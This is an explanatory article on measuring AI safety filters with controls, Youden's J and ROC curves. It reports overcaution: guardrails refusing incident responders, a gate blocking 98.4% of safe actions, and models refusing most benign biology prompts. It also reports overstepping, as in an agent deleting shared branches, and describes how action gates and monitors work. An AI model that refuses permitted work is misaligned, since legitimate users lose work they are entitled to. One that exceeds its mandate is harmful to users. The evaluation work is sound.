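# Using positive controls to show that AI safety filters do not simply refuse everything

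## What safety filters do, and why a perfect block rate proves little

An AI safety filter allows or blocks requests to an AI system, the system's answers, or actions the system proposes. Developers add filters to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, because a model's own training to decline harmful requests sometimes fails. Filters also make mistakes, letting some harmful material through and blocking some legitimate uses. A test made up only of harmful inputs can't detect wrongful blocking, so a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

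Filters come in two forms. A *guard classifier* is a model or rule that labels a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe, so that the surrounding system can block the unsafe ones. An *action gate* allows or blocks an AI agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. An agent is a language model that works through tools, for instance by running commands on a computer.

### Where filters sit

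The AI company Anthropic runs guard classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5.2. According to the company's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, these classifiers check every request for a few sensitive subjects, including techniques for attacking computer systems and areas of biology, such as virology, that can be used for both medicine and weapons. When a classifier flags a request, the system usually passes it to a less capable model and tells the user. A block can come before the answer begins or partway through it. The classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

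Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an action gate called auto mode, which is the default setting according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. Auto mode would block that command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

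A guard classifier can check the prompt, the model's answer, or both. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) compares two arrangements for a guard named Jev, which scores texts for harmfulness. In the simpler one, Jev scores the prompt, and the system blocks it at 0.50 or above. In the tiered one, the system blocks prompts that score 0.90 or above and passes those below 0.30 straight to the model. For prompts in between, the model writes an answer, which Jev scores without seeing the prompt. An action gate acts later, after an agent decides to use a tool but before the tool runs. One such gate, auto mode's classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. File reads and edits inside the user's project skip the classifier.

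How well a guard works depends on where it is placed. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts, final answers, and reasoning traces, the intermediate text that some models write before they answer. Fourteen of the 18 did best on prompts, and the reasoning traces were the hardest to judge. A guard's good results on prompts are therefore weak evidence that it will work well on a model's output.

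### The four outcomes and the two rates

Wherever a filter is placed, it receives some inputs that its operator's rules prohibit and some that they permit. It either blocks or allows each one, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Filter blocks | Filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited input** | Correct block | Miss |
| **Legitimate input** | False block | Correct pass |

The *catch rate* is the share of prohibited inputs that the filter blocks:

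catch rate = correct blocks ÷ (correct blocks + misses)

The *false-block rate* is the share of legitimate inputs that the filter blocks:

false-block rate = false blocks ÷ (false blocks + correct passes)

Other authors call the catch rate sensitivity, recall or the true positive rate, and they call the false-block rate the false positive rate. Many papers on guards report the false negative rate, which is one minus the catch rate.

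Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so Anthropic could measure the two rates of auto mode on different material. On 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees, the gate had a false-block rate of 0.4%, or about 40 calls. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, it missed 17%, for a catch rate of 83%. Neither rate can be worked out from the other, however much data there is for one row.

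### Two filters with the same perfect score

Suppose a tester sends two filters, A and B, the same 100 harmful prompts. Both block all 100, so both have a catch rate of 100%. The tester then sends each filter 100 legitimate prompts (requests for recipes, questions about medicine doses, and help with a password program). Filter A blocks three of them, while filter B blocks all 100. Filter A is excellent, but filter B is a *blanket refuser*, a filter that blocks everything or nearly everything, whatever the input.

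The harmful prompts alone could not have distinguished filter A from filter B, however many there were. Filter B would have blocked 10,000 harmful prompts, too. The false-block rate on a test with only harmful prompts is undefined (zero divided by zero), because the test contains no legitimate inputs.

A perfect block rate is weak evidence that a filter blocks everything rather than only harmful prompts. Suppose a good filter catches 98% of harmful prompts. The probability that it blocks 100 out of 100 is 0.98^100, or about 13%. A filter that blocks everything is certain to get the same result, which makes a perfect score about 7.5 times as likely from that filter as from the good one. Testers usually have reasons from outside the test to think that filters that block everything are rare, and those reasons may well outweigh the factor of 7.5.

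It is fairly common for a filter to catch most harmful inputs and still let benign ones through. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports on filters placed in front of a model that answers medical questions. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions. Llama Guard also wrongly blocked 6.4% of the benign clinical questions, and ShieldGemma 1.3%. A third filter, OpenAI's moderation service, blocked only 46% of the harmful questions and 0.1% of the benign ones. Without the benign questions, a reader could not have chosen between Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, or known that either was usable in a clinic.

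Some prominent safety tests include no legitimate inputs. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts in each language, covering 12 categories of hazard, and gives its top grade to a system with fewer than 0.1% violating responses. It tests filters only as parts of whole chatbots. A chatbot whose filter refused all 12,000 prompts would have no violating responses and would earn the top grade. In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons acknowledges that a system could produce neither hazardous nor useful output, but believes such a system would be "an outlier". That assumption is reasonable for commercial chatbots, because customers would notice the problem within minutes, but less so for a filter that an engineer has just configured and nobody has yet used for ordinary work.

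### A gate that blocked 98.4% of safe actions

Yang (2026) tested one such filter in *AgentTrust*, which compares several action gates on 630 scenarios. Each scenario consists of one action that an agent might propose, such as a shell command or a change to a cloud service. The benchmark labels 188 of the actions safe, 98 moderately risky and 344 dangerous. This filter used NeMo Guardrails, Nvidia's toolkit for putting programmable checks around chatbots. Yang gave the toolkit's check on user input a custom prompt that asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 whether an action was safe, and used the reply as the gate's verdict.

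This gate flagged all 344 dangerous actions, but it also flagged 185 of the 188 safe ones, a false positive rate of 98.4%. On a separate set of 300 scenarios, it flagged 96.2% of the safe actions. Yang's list of its errors includes routine commands such as `git status`, which only displays the state of a code repository.

The other gates in the comparison put those figures in proportion. The table derives the catch rates from Yang's false negative rates.

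| Gate, on Yang's 630 scenarios | Dangerous actions caught | Safe actions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails input check with DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| AgentTrust rules plus DeepSeek-V3 as second opinion | 99.7% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3, asked directly | 98.3% | 3.2% |
| AgentTrust rules alone | 93.6% | 2.1% |
| List of 50 forbidden text patterns | 14.8% | 0.0% |

A buyer who saw only the middle column would pick the gate that is useless for work. The gate in the last row has the opposite problem. Its short list of forbidden patterns interferes with no safe actions but misses most of the dangerous ones. Yang counts any verdict other than "allow" on a safe action as a false positive, even a warning, so the right-hand column may overstate the false-block rate for gates that can issue warnings.

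Overall accuracy only weakly indicates the problem. The NeMo gate agreed with the benchmark's labels in 55.1% of scenarios. A gate that blocked all 630 actions without reading them would have agreed in 344, or 54.6%. The difference is the three safe actions that the NeMo gate let through. A reader who knew the accuracy but not the mix of labels could easily mistake 55.1% for the score of a mediocre gate that sometimes works.

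The cause is less certain. Yang blames the toolkit's design, which is meant for moderating chat, where an occasional wrong refusal does little harm, and denies that the result is an artifact of tuning. Yet the same DeepSeek-V3, asked directly with a different short prompt, flagged only 3.2% of the safe actions. The underlying model could distinguish most safe actions from unsafe ones, so the fault lay in the check that Yang adapted or in the prompt written for it. The result is good evidence about that one set-up but poor evidence about NeMo Guardrails in its intended use, especially as Yang was comparing it with Yang's own product.

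### What false blocks cost

In July 2026, intruders broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Its security team wanted to use language models to analyze the logs, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' guardrails blocked those requests because the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own machines. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, calls this burden on defenders a "safety penalty" and says that the refusal delayed the response. Hugging Face puts more emphasis on the speed of the analysis, which ultimately took hours instead of days.

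A false block can be a minor setback for an agent that has another way to finish the job. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds an alternative, so Anthropic counts a false block as one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user to step in. A filter that refused everything would therefore halt every session at the third action it reviewed.

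Too many interruptions also weaken safety. Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve commands one by one. They approved 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that over time people stopped paying close attention to them. The alternative was a setting that switched off all permission prompts. An operator whose filter keeps blocking ordinary work is similarly tempted to remove it.

### Strict filters and blanket refusers

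Many filters block legitimate inputs on purpose. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign but close enough to dangerous ones that the classifier blocks them too. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users. It then retrained the classifier on more detailed rules about benign uses, and in its tests the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The classifier now allows most questions about lab results and symptoms but still blocks professional virology and drug design.

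That filter was strict, but its verdict still depended on the input. It blocked biology, including much harmless biology, and let users continue with other subjects. A blanket refuser's verdict hardly depends on the input, so its false-block rate is close to its catch rate. For Yang's NeMo gate, the two rates are 1.6 percentage points apart. The first stage of auto mode is also strict, because it is instructed to err on the side of blocking, but by Anthropic's figures it blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions and 93.4% of overreaching ones. A second, slower stage then re-examines whatever the first has flagged. In diagnostic testing, the gap between the two rates is called Youden's J.

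Whether a filter appears to refuse everything depends on which legitimate inputs the tester sends. A tester who sent the original Fable 5 classifier only biology questions would have concluded that it blocked everything, while one who sent only cooking questions would have found no false blocks. Over-refusal benchmarks are collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and strict filters make most of their false blocks on prompts like these.

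## What a positive control is, and which input plays that part for a filter

The legitimate prompts that distinguished filter A from filter B were controls, meaning test inputs whose correct result the tester knows in advance. Laboratory scientists run controls alongside unknown samples to check that a test can produce both possible results. Drug regulators apply the same reasoning to clinical trials, and it also applies to filters, although researchers disagree about which input to call the positive control.

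### Controls in a laboratory assay

An *assay* is a laboratory procedure that detects or measures something in a sample. For example, an assay might turn a liquid yellow when a certain enzyme is present. The technician adds two tubes with known contents to every run. The *positive control* contains purified enzyme and should turn yellow. The *negative control* contains everything except the enzyme and should stay clear.

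If the positive control stays clear, something, perhaps a spoiled chemical, is preventing the reaction, so a clear sample is no evidence that the enzyme is absent. If the negative control turns yellow, the color has some other source, perhaps contamination, so a yellow sample is no evidence that the enzyme is present. The technician can use the run only if both controls give the expected result.

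| Positive control | Negative control | What the technician learns about unknown samples |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Clear | The color depends on the enzyme |
| Clear | Clear | Nothing, because the assay may be unable to turn yellow |
| Yellow | Yellow | Nothing, because the assay may turn everything yellow |
| Clear | Yellow | Nothing, and someone may have swapped the tubes |

A filter that blocks everything is like the assay that turns every tube yellow. Running more tubes of purified enzyme would not reveal the assay's fault, just as sending more harmful prompts would not have revealed filter B's.

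Controls also have to resemble the real samples. An assay may react to a large dose of purified enzyme and still miss the traces found in patients. Bray and Carpenter (2017), in *Advanced Assay Development Guidelines for Image-Based High Content Screening and Analysis*, warn that scientists are tempted to pick very strong positive controls because these make an assay look good. They recommend controls about as strong as the effects the scientist hopes to find. They have also seen screens succeed without any positive control. But a laboratory can repeat a promising result before acting on it, while a filter's block usually takes effect at once.

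### Assay sensitivity in drug trials

A clinical trial can fail in the same way as an assay. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines *assay sensitivity* as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The document is the American edition of a guideline from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug rules among regulators. The guideline is still current in Europe, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E10 Choice of control group in clinical trials*.

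When a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial could not have detected a drug that does. The patients may have skipped their pills, for example, or most of them may have recovered without help. To tell which, the guideline suggests adding a third group, or arm, that takes a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo, the trial can detect an effective drug, so the new drug's failure is evidence that it doesn't work. If the known drug fails too, the trial can't show whether the new one works.

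The Hypericum Depression Trial Study Group (2002) reported that result in *Effect of Hypericum perforatum (St John's wort) in major depressive disorder*. The group randomly assigned 340 patients with depression to St John's wort, a placebo or sertraline, an established antidepressant included to check the trial's sensitivity. Neither treatment differed significantly from the placebo on either main measure. The share of patients who responded fully was 31.9% on the placebo, 24.8% on sertraline and 23.9% on St John's wort. Without the sertraline arm, a reader might have concluded that St John's wort was useless, but the same reasoning would imply that sertraline was useless too.

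Sertraline did beat the placebo on a secondary measure, a rating of the patients' improvement, so the trial had some sensitivity. The study group acknowledged that low assay sensitivity might explain the result, but thought it notable that St John's wort showed no trend toward a benefit. That is some evidence against the herb, but it would have been much stronger if sertraline had clearly worked.

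A failed control can have two explanations. According to Psychiatric Times' *Studies Weigh Antidepressants Against Herbs and Placebos*, some critics blamed the trial's poor sensitivity, while critics of antidepressants thought the result supported their view of the drugs. Similarly, when a filter blocks a request that the tester considers legitimate, the filter may be wrong, or the tester may have mislabeled the request.

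The guideline's warning about trials that try to show two drugs are equally good is even closer to the problem with filters. Two drugs also look alike if neither worked, so a careless trial is more likely to find them equal. A test with only harmful prompts has the same bias. If a bug prevents the prompts from reaching the model, no attack succeeds and the score is perfect. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, listed twelve defects in how they and others measure refusals, and half of them made models look safer than they were. The authors suspect that such errors last longer because nobody looks for a bug when a result is reassuring.

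### Which input deserves the name

A positive control is an input for which the event of interest must occur, so the choice of input depends on the event. The positive control is a harmful input when a tester wants to show that a filter can block, and a legitimate input when the tester wants to show that it can let things through. Both uses fit the laboratory definition.

Published work uses the term both ways. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tests how language models respond to prompts about biological research, uses "positive control" for 15 prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time. Its "negative control" is a set of programming tasks that should draw almost no refusals. *Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "positive control" for the opposite case, an operation that must succeed before a test of a prohibition can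 count.

Papers also use the term "negative control" in different ways. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests grading instructions written by language models. A model could do well on the study's unanswerable questions by writing instructions that always reward an answer of "the evidence is insufficient", so the study adds 48 answerable questions and calls them a negative control. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, labels 605 harmless genes "must allow" but applies "negative-control" to four other cases, including harmless disclaimers that the system should not refuse.

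Naming each test input after its correct verdict avoids confusion. A *must-allow control* is an input known in advance to be legitimate, which a working filter has to let through. A *must-block control* is one known in advance to be prohibited, which a working filter has to stop. The must-allow control is the positive control for the claim that a filter doesn't refuse everything.

### What one passed control refutes

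Must-allow controls can separate a good filter from one that blocks everything, because a filter that lets even one of them through does not block everything. Must-block controls do little to separate the two, as filters A and B showed.

That conclusion assumes that the filter was switched on and received the input. If the filter stops a must-block control in the same session, that is good evidence of both, and it shows that the filter isn't stuck on "allow". The must-allow control rules out a filter stuck on "block", so the two controls support each other, as they do in the laboratory.

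A harmful input that gets through would also show that the filter doesn't block everything, but only because the filter made a mistake. A good filter is supposed to pass a must-allow control.

If one safe input gets through, that shows only that the filter does not block everything. Yang's NeMo gate let through three of 188 safe actions, so it did not block everything, but it was still useless for work. If a tester sent that gate 100 similar actions, there would be about an 80% chance that at least one got through.

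*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gives a less extreme example. It compares ways of using a language model to review an agent's requests, 80 of them lawful and 80 forbidden. Two arrangements, "structured review" and "schema review", both used the model Qwen3.5-9B, and neither let any forbidden request run. Schema review let 71 of the lawful requests run, but structured review let only ten. Structured review stopped 58 of the forbidden requests because the reviewer returned no usable decision, and it correctly denied the other 22. The ten lawful requests that ran prove that structured review didn't block everything, but an operator would still reject it.

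### What a passed control leaves open

A filter may pass several must-allow controls and block every must-block control without usefully distinguishing harmful inputs from harmless ones. Each of the rival explanations below accounts for this result and requires different controls.

| Rival explanation | How it could survive a small test | Controls that rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks most inputs at random | A few legitimate inputs get through by luck | Enough controls of both kinds to compare the two block rates |
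| The filter blocks alarming words | The must-allow controls contain no such words | Legitimate inputs with those words, and harmful inputs without them |
| The filter blocks a whole topic or type of input | The must-allow controls come from elsewhere | Legitimate inputs of the same topic or type as the harmful ones |
| The filter allows a memorized list and blocks the rest | The must-allow controls are on the list | New must-allow controls, written after developers have finished the filter |

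A filter that blocked 95% of inputs at random would have about a 60% chance of stopping all of ten harmful inputs and about a 64% chance of letting through at least one of 20 legitimate inputs. A tester who asked only for "all attacks blocked, and something allowed" could easily accept it. A tester who required correct verdicts on ten must-block and ten must-allow controls would almost certainly reject it, because a random filter has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all 20 right, whatever its blocking rate.

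A filter can act almost at random if it relies on a signal unrelated to whether an action is authorized. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) examines guards that try to detect when outside text, such as a web page, is steering an agent. But legitimate tasks often require an agent to act on outside text. One guard, AttriGuard, blocked 113 of 240 authorized actions, and the study could not establish that it blocked unauthorized actions more often.

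*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) points out that a filter attending mainly to harmful-sounding terms may flag harmless requests that contain them. Such a filter would block "How do I kill a Linux process?" but allow a request for a soup recipe, so testing with the recipe wouldn't reveal the problem. The tester needs a control that is a *hard benign input*, a legitimate input that resembles a harmful one in wording or topic. The tester also needs must-block controls in plain or euphemistic language, because a filter that relies on alarming words will tend to miss them.

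A filter that refuses a whole topic or type of input can still pass controls drawn from outside it. The original Fable 5 classifier, which blocked nearly all biology, would have passed controls about cooking. Ge and colleagues deal with the same problem in software that controls a coding agent's access to files. One of their tests uses a symlink, a file that redirects to another file. The symlink points outside the folder in which the agent may work, and the software passes if the outside file's contents never reach the language model. Software that refused all symlinks would also pass, so the researchers repeat the read with a symlink that points inside the permitted folder, and this time the contents must reach the model. The two symlinks form a *matched pair*, two inputs alike in everything except the feature that makes one permitted and the other prohibited.

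If the permitted read fails, Ge and colleagues record the original test as a failure, even if it passed. They call such a pass a "vacuous pass". Of their 328 test cases, 130 depend on at least one positive control. Passing a control earns no points, so software can't raise its score by passing easy ones.

A gate that allows a memorized list of 50 commands and blocks all others would pass every must-allow control drawn from that list. A developer could produce such a gate unintentionally by tuning it on the published test. If a gate also passes new controls that aren't light rewordings of old ones, memorization is an unlikely explanation. *Metis* (2026) describes a system that supervises agents' use of tools. A small test covered one authorized and one unauthorized action on each of five routes, and the system's permission check got all ten right, which random guessing would do once in 1,024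 attempts. *Metis* rightly presents this as a check of those declared cases and not as a measure of accuracy on arbitrary tools, since a rule written for ten known cases could get the same score.

None of these controls rules out every other explanation for a filter's behavior. A filter may rely on a cue that no tester has thought of, such as prompt length, and a matched pair rules out only the cues that its two prompts share. The controls can still narrow the remaining explanations to ones closer to the rule the filter is supposed to apply.

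### Running both inputs with the filter on and off

Even a well-chosen control can mislead if something other than the filter determines the outcome. The model behind the filter may refuse a harmful request by itself, and a legitimate task may fail because a password has expired. The remedy is to run each input once with the filter on and once with it off. With two kinds of input, harmful and legitimate, the test then has four arms.

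| Arm | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful input, filter off | The harmful answer or action goes through | Something else stopped it, so the filter can't take credit for stopping this input |
| Harmful input, filter on | The filter blocks it | The filter missed it or never received it |
| Legitimate input, filter off | The task succeeds | The task, the model or the test set-up is at fault, so this input can't serve as a must-allow control |
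| Legitimate input, filter on | The task succeeds | The filter probably blocked it wrongly, if the task succeeded with the filter off |

An invented example shows how the filter-off arms change the figures. With the filter on, a system stops 97 of 100 harmful requests and completes 90 of 100 legitimate ones. With the filter off, it still stops 40 of the harmful requests and completes 96 of the legitimate ones. If those 40 are among the 97, the filter stops 57 of the 60 harmful requests that would otherwise have gone through, or 95%. If the 90 completed tasks are among the 96, the filter blocks six of the 96 legitimate tasks that the system would otherwise have completed, or about 6%. The other four legitimate tasks fail even with the filter off.

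These calculations require the same inputs in both arms, matched one by one. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so a task may fail with the filter off and succeed with it on. *Same Operation, Different Permission* counts changes in both directions when it compares two versions of a reviewer. Lawful requests that only the old version completed count as lost, and those that only the new version completed count as gained. The change in the total alone could hide many losses if there were a similar number of gains.

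The arm that runs the harmful input without a filter is the easiest to neglect, because it means letting a prohibited action happen. A tester can make it safe by using an isolated computer, worthless files or a stand-in for the real server. *Metis* includes a small version of this comparison. The system blocked an unauthorized action when it had a permission gate and a restricted set of tools, and the action went through after the researchers removed both. The result, from one case per condition, shows that the protections together mattered, but not how much each contributed.

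An operating system may also stop an action before the filter's decision has any effect. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (2026) avoids this by directing the prohibited action at an area of the test computer that the operating system lets the agent change but the gate is supposed to protect. If the area stays intact after the agent tries to change it, the gate blocked the change. A separate area, which only the administrator can change, tests the operating system's own protection.

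In some tests, the filter can't be switched off because it is built into the program. Ge and colleagues instead look for a way to read the file that the filter doesn't cover. Their rule against reading outside the permitted folder applies to the file-reading tool but not to typed commands, so they open the same symlink with a typed command. If that also fails to read the outside file, then the file's absence from the first test isn't evidence that the filter blocked it.

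A simple mistake can remove the filter-off arms. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents. The plan was to run them with and without written rules, each with the gate on and off, but the script ran them only with the gate on. The gate's log records which requests it denied, so its blocks can be counted, but the log can't show what the agents would have done without a gate.

### Z-prime and its trouble with skewed scores

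So far, each control has had a verdict of "block" or "allow". Like Jev, many guard classifiers also produce a score, typically between 0 and 1. Laboratories have a standard way to summarize how far apart the scores of two groups of controls lie. According to Technology Networks, a science publication, the measure dates from 1999. Its name is the Z-prime factor, written Z′:

Z′ = 1 − 3(σₚ + σₙ) ÷ |μₚ − μₙ|

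Here μₚ and μₙ are the mean scores of the positive and negative controls, and σₚ and σₙ are their standard deviations, which measure how far scores spread around each mean. If each group's scores follow a bell curve, nearly all of them lie within three standard deviations of its mean. Z′ is the gap between these two ranges divided by the distance between the means, and it is negative when the ranges overlap. Swapping the two groups doesn't change Z′, so the disagreement over which control is "positive" doesn't affect it.

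Take an invented guard C, with a mean score of 0.90 on must-block controls and 0.10 on must-allow controls, and standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.05:

Z′ = 1 − 3(0.04 + 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 1 − 0.27 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 0.66

Bray and Carpenter reproduce the usual scale, which rates an assay as excellent if its value is 0.5 or more, marginal if it is between 0 and 0.5, and unusable if it is negative. Guard C is excellent on this scale. The table adds three more invented guards, all with a threshold of 0.50.

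| Guard | Must-block scores | Must-allow scores | Errors at 0.50 | Z′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Mean 0.90, standard deviation 0.04 | Mean 0.10, standard deviation 0.05 | Almost none | 0.66 |
| D | Mean 0.97, standard deviation 0.02 | Mean 0.95, standard deviation 0.02 | Blocks everything | −5.00 |
| E | Eight at 0.99, two at 0.55 | Eight at 0.01, two at 0.45 | None | −0.38 |
| F | 1,000 at 0.99 | 990 at 0.01, ten at 0.99 | Blocks 1% of legitimate inputs | 0.70 |

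Z′ reveals the problem with guard D, which gives harmful and harmless inputs almost the same score. But it wrongly ranks guard F above guard E. Guard E gets an "unusable" value even though it sorts all 20 controls correctly, while guard F gets an "excellent" value despite wrongly blocking ten legitimate inputs.

Z′ is misleading here because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve. A guard's scores often cluster near 0 and 1, with a few doubtful cases in between. Guard E's must-allow scores have a mean of 0.098 and a standard deviation of about 0.186, so the three-deviation range runs from −0.46 to 0.65. But no score can be below zero, and the highest actual score is only 0.45. Guard E does have a real weakness, since its two groups are only 0.10 apart at their closest, but the low Z′ greatly exaggerates it. In guard F, the 990 scores at 0.01 keep the standard deviation small despite the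 ten serious errors, so Z′ doesn't reveal them.

Bray and Carpenter describe a one-tailed version of Z′ for skewed results, which calculates the spread only from scores between the two groups' medians. It helps when the long tails point away from the other group, because the calculation then leaves them out. When a guard's scores crowd against 0 and 1, the tails point toward the other group, so this version still includes them. Z′ is also little use for an action gate that returns only a verdict. Bray and Carpenter's alternatives include the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which compares correct and false detections at every threshold and doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve.

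## How to measure whether a filter discriminates

A filter discriminates if it blocks prohibited inputs more often than legitimate ones. To rank filters on this, testers usually combine the catch rate and the false-block rate into one score. Some scores give no credit to a filter that blocks everything, but others, including the F1 score used in many papers on safety filters, can rank it above filters that work.

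### Youden's J and the likelihood ratio

*Youden's J* is the difference between the two rates:

J = catch rate − false-block rate

J is 1 for a filter that makes no mistakes and 0 for one that blocks both kinds of input at the same rate. It is negative for a filter that blocks legitimate inputs at a higher rate than prohibited ones. Claude Code's auto mode, with a catch rate of 83% and a false-block rate of 0.4%, has a J of about 0.83. For Yang's NeMo gate, J is about 0.02.

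Some papers instead report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the catch rate and the share of legitimate inputs the filter allows. It equals (1 + J) ÷ 2, so a filter that refuses everything scores 0.5.

The *positive likelihood ratio* divides the two rates instead of subtracting them:

positive likelihood ratio = catch rate ÷ false-block rate

The ratio measures how strongly a block indicates that an input is prohibited. Auto mode has a ratio of about 208, so its blocks are strong evidence, whereas the NeMo gate's blocks are almost no evidence because its ratio is 1.02.

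J and the likelihood ratio can disagree. A filter that catches half of all attacks and never blocks a legitimate input has a J of 0.5, and so does a filter that catches every attack but blocks half of all legitimate inputs. The first filter's likelihood ratio is infinite, while the second's is only 2. The two filters suit very different jobs, so a report should give the share of attacks caught and the share of legitimate inputs blocked alongside any summary figure.

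### Why J is zero for any filter that ignores its input

The proof takes two lines:

1. A filter that ignores its input blocks prohibited and legitimate inputs with the same probability, b, so its catch rate and its false-block rate both equal b.
2. Therefore J = b − b = 0.

The value of b makes no difference. It is 1 for a filter that always blocks, 0 for one that never blocks, and between 0 and 1 for one that blocks at random. A random filter may score slightly above or below zero on a small test by chance, but a filter that always blocks scores exactly zero on any test with both kinds of input.

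The reverse doesn't hold, because a filter can respond to its input and still have a J of zero. Suppose a filter blocks every prompt longer than 200 words. If harmful and legitimate prompts are equally likely to be that long, J is zero even though the filter responds to prompt length.

Random blocking can also make a filter look better on a test that contains only attacks. Suppose a filter catches 80% of attacks and blocks 5% of legitimate inputs, so its J is 0.75. Its developer then makes it block a random half of the inputs it would have allowed. The catch rate rises to 90%, so half as many attacks succeed. But the false-block rate rises to 52.5%, and J falls by half, to 0.375.

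### The ROC curve and the area under it

A guard that produces a score has a different catch rate and false-block rate at each threshold. The *receiver operating characteristic curve*, or ROC curve, plots these pairs of rates, with the false-block rate on the horizontal axis and the catch rate on the vertical.

A hypothetical guard scores eight test inputs and blocks any that score at or above a threshold. The four harmful inputs score 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and the four legitimate ones score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10.

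| Threshold | Catch rate | False-block rate | J | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0 | Undefined |
| 0.75 | 50% | 0% | 0.50 | Infinite |
| 0.50 | 75% | 25% | 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.00 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

A filter's ROC curve starts at the bottom left, where the filter blocks nothing, and ends at the top right, where the threshold is zero and even a good filter blocks everything. Filters that ignore their input lie on the diagonal between those corners, and Youden's J is a filter's height above that diagonal.

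The *area under the curve*, written AUC or AUROC, summarizes a guard's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a random harmful input scores higher than a random legitimate one, with ties counting as half. The eight inputs above make 16 such pairs, and the harmful input scores higher in 13 of them, so the AUC is 13 ÷ 16, or about 0.81. The AUC is 1 if the guard scores every harmful input above every legitimate one, and 0.5 if it gives every input the same score, because every pair is then a tie.

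An action gate that returns only "allow" or "block" produces one point instead of a curve, so the figures to report are J and the two rates.

### Scores that favor a blanket refuser

The *F1 score* combines recall (the catch rate) with precision, the share of a filter's blocks that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A blanket refuser has a recall of 1. It blocks the whole test set, so its precision is the share of the test set that is harmful. If π stands for that share, then

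F1 = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

A filter that refuses everything has an F1 of 0.67 when half the test set is harmful and 0.89 when 80% is. On the second test set, a filter that caught 60% of harmful inputs and blocked only 2% of legitimate ones would have a lower F1, 0.75, although its Youden's J would be 0.58 and the first filter's would be zero.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found the same problem in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model labels records of an agent's behavior as safe or unsafe. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models they tested, all released in 2024 or 2025, scored lower, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

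Their figures also include two models that F1 barely distinguishes. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly passed 97% of the safe records and had an F1 of 0.702. Llama 3.1 8B passed only 4%, so it is close to a blanket refuser, yet its F1 also works out at about 0.70. The models' balanced accuracies of 0.76 and 0.52 correspond to J values of 0.52 and 0.04.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that get past a filter. It omits legitimate inputs, so a filter that refuses everything gets a perfect 0%. A refusal rate measured only on harmful prompts has the same flaw. If the prompts include both harmful and legitimate ones, the refusal rate counts correct and incorrect refusals together.

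*RefusalBench* shows how misleading a refusal rate can be. Weidener and colleagues sent 19 models biology prompts with matched wording at three levels of risk. To calculate J, they counted refusals of the riskiest prompts, labeled "dual-use", as catches and refusals of the benign prompts as false blocks. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | All prompts refused | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | J |
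|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100.0% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 |

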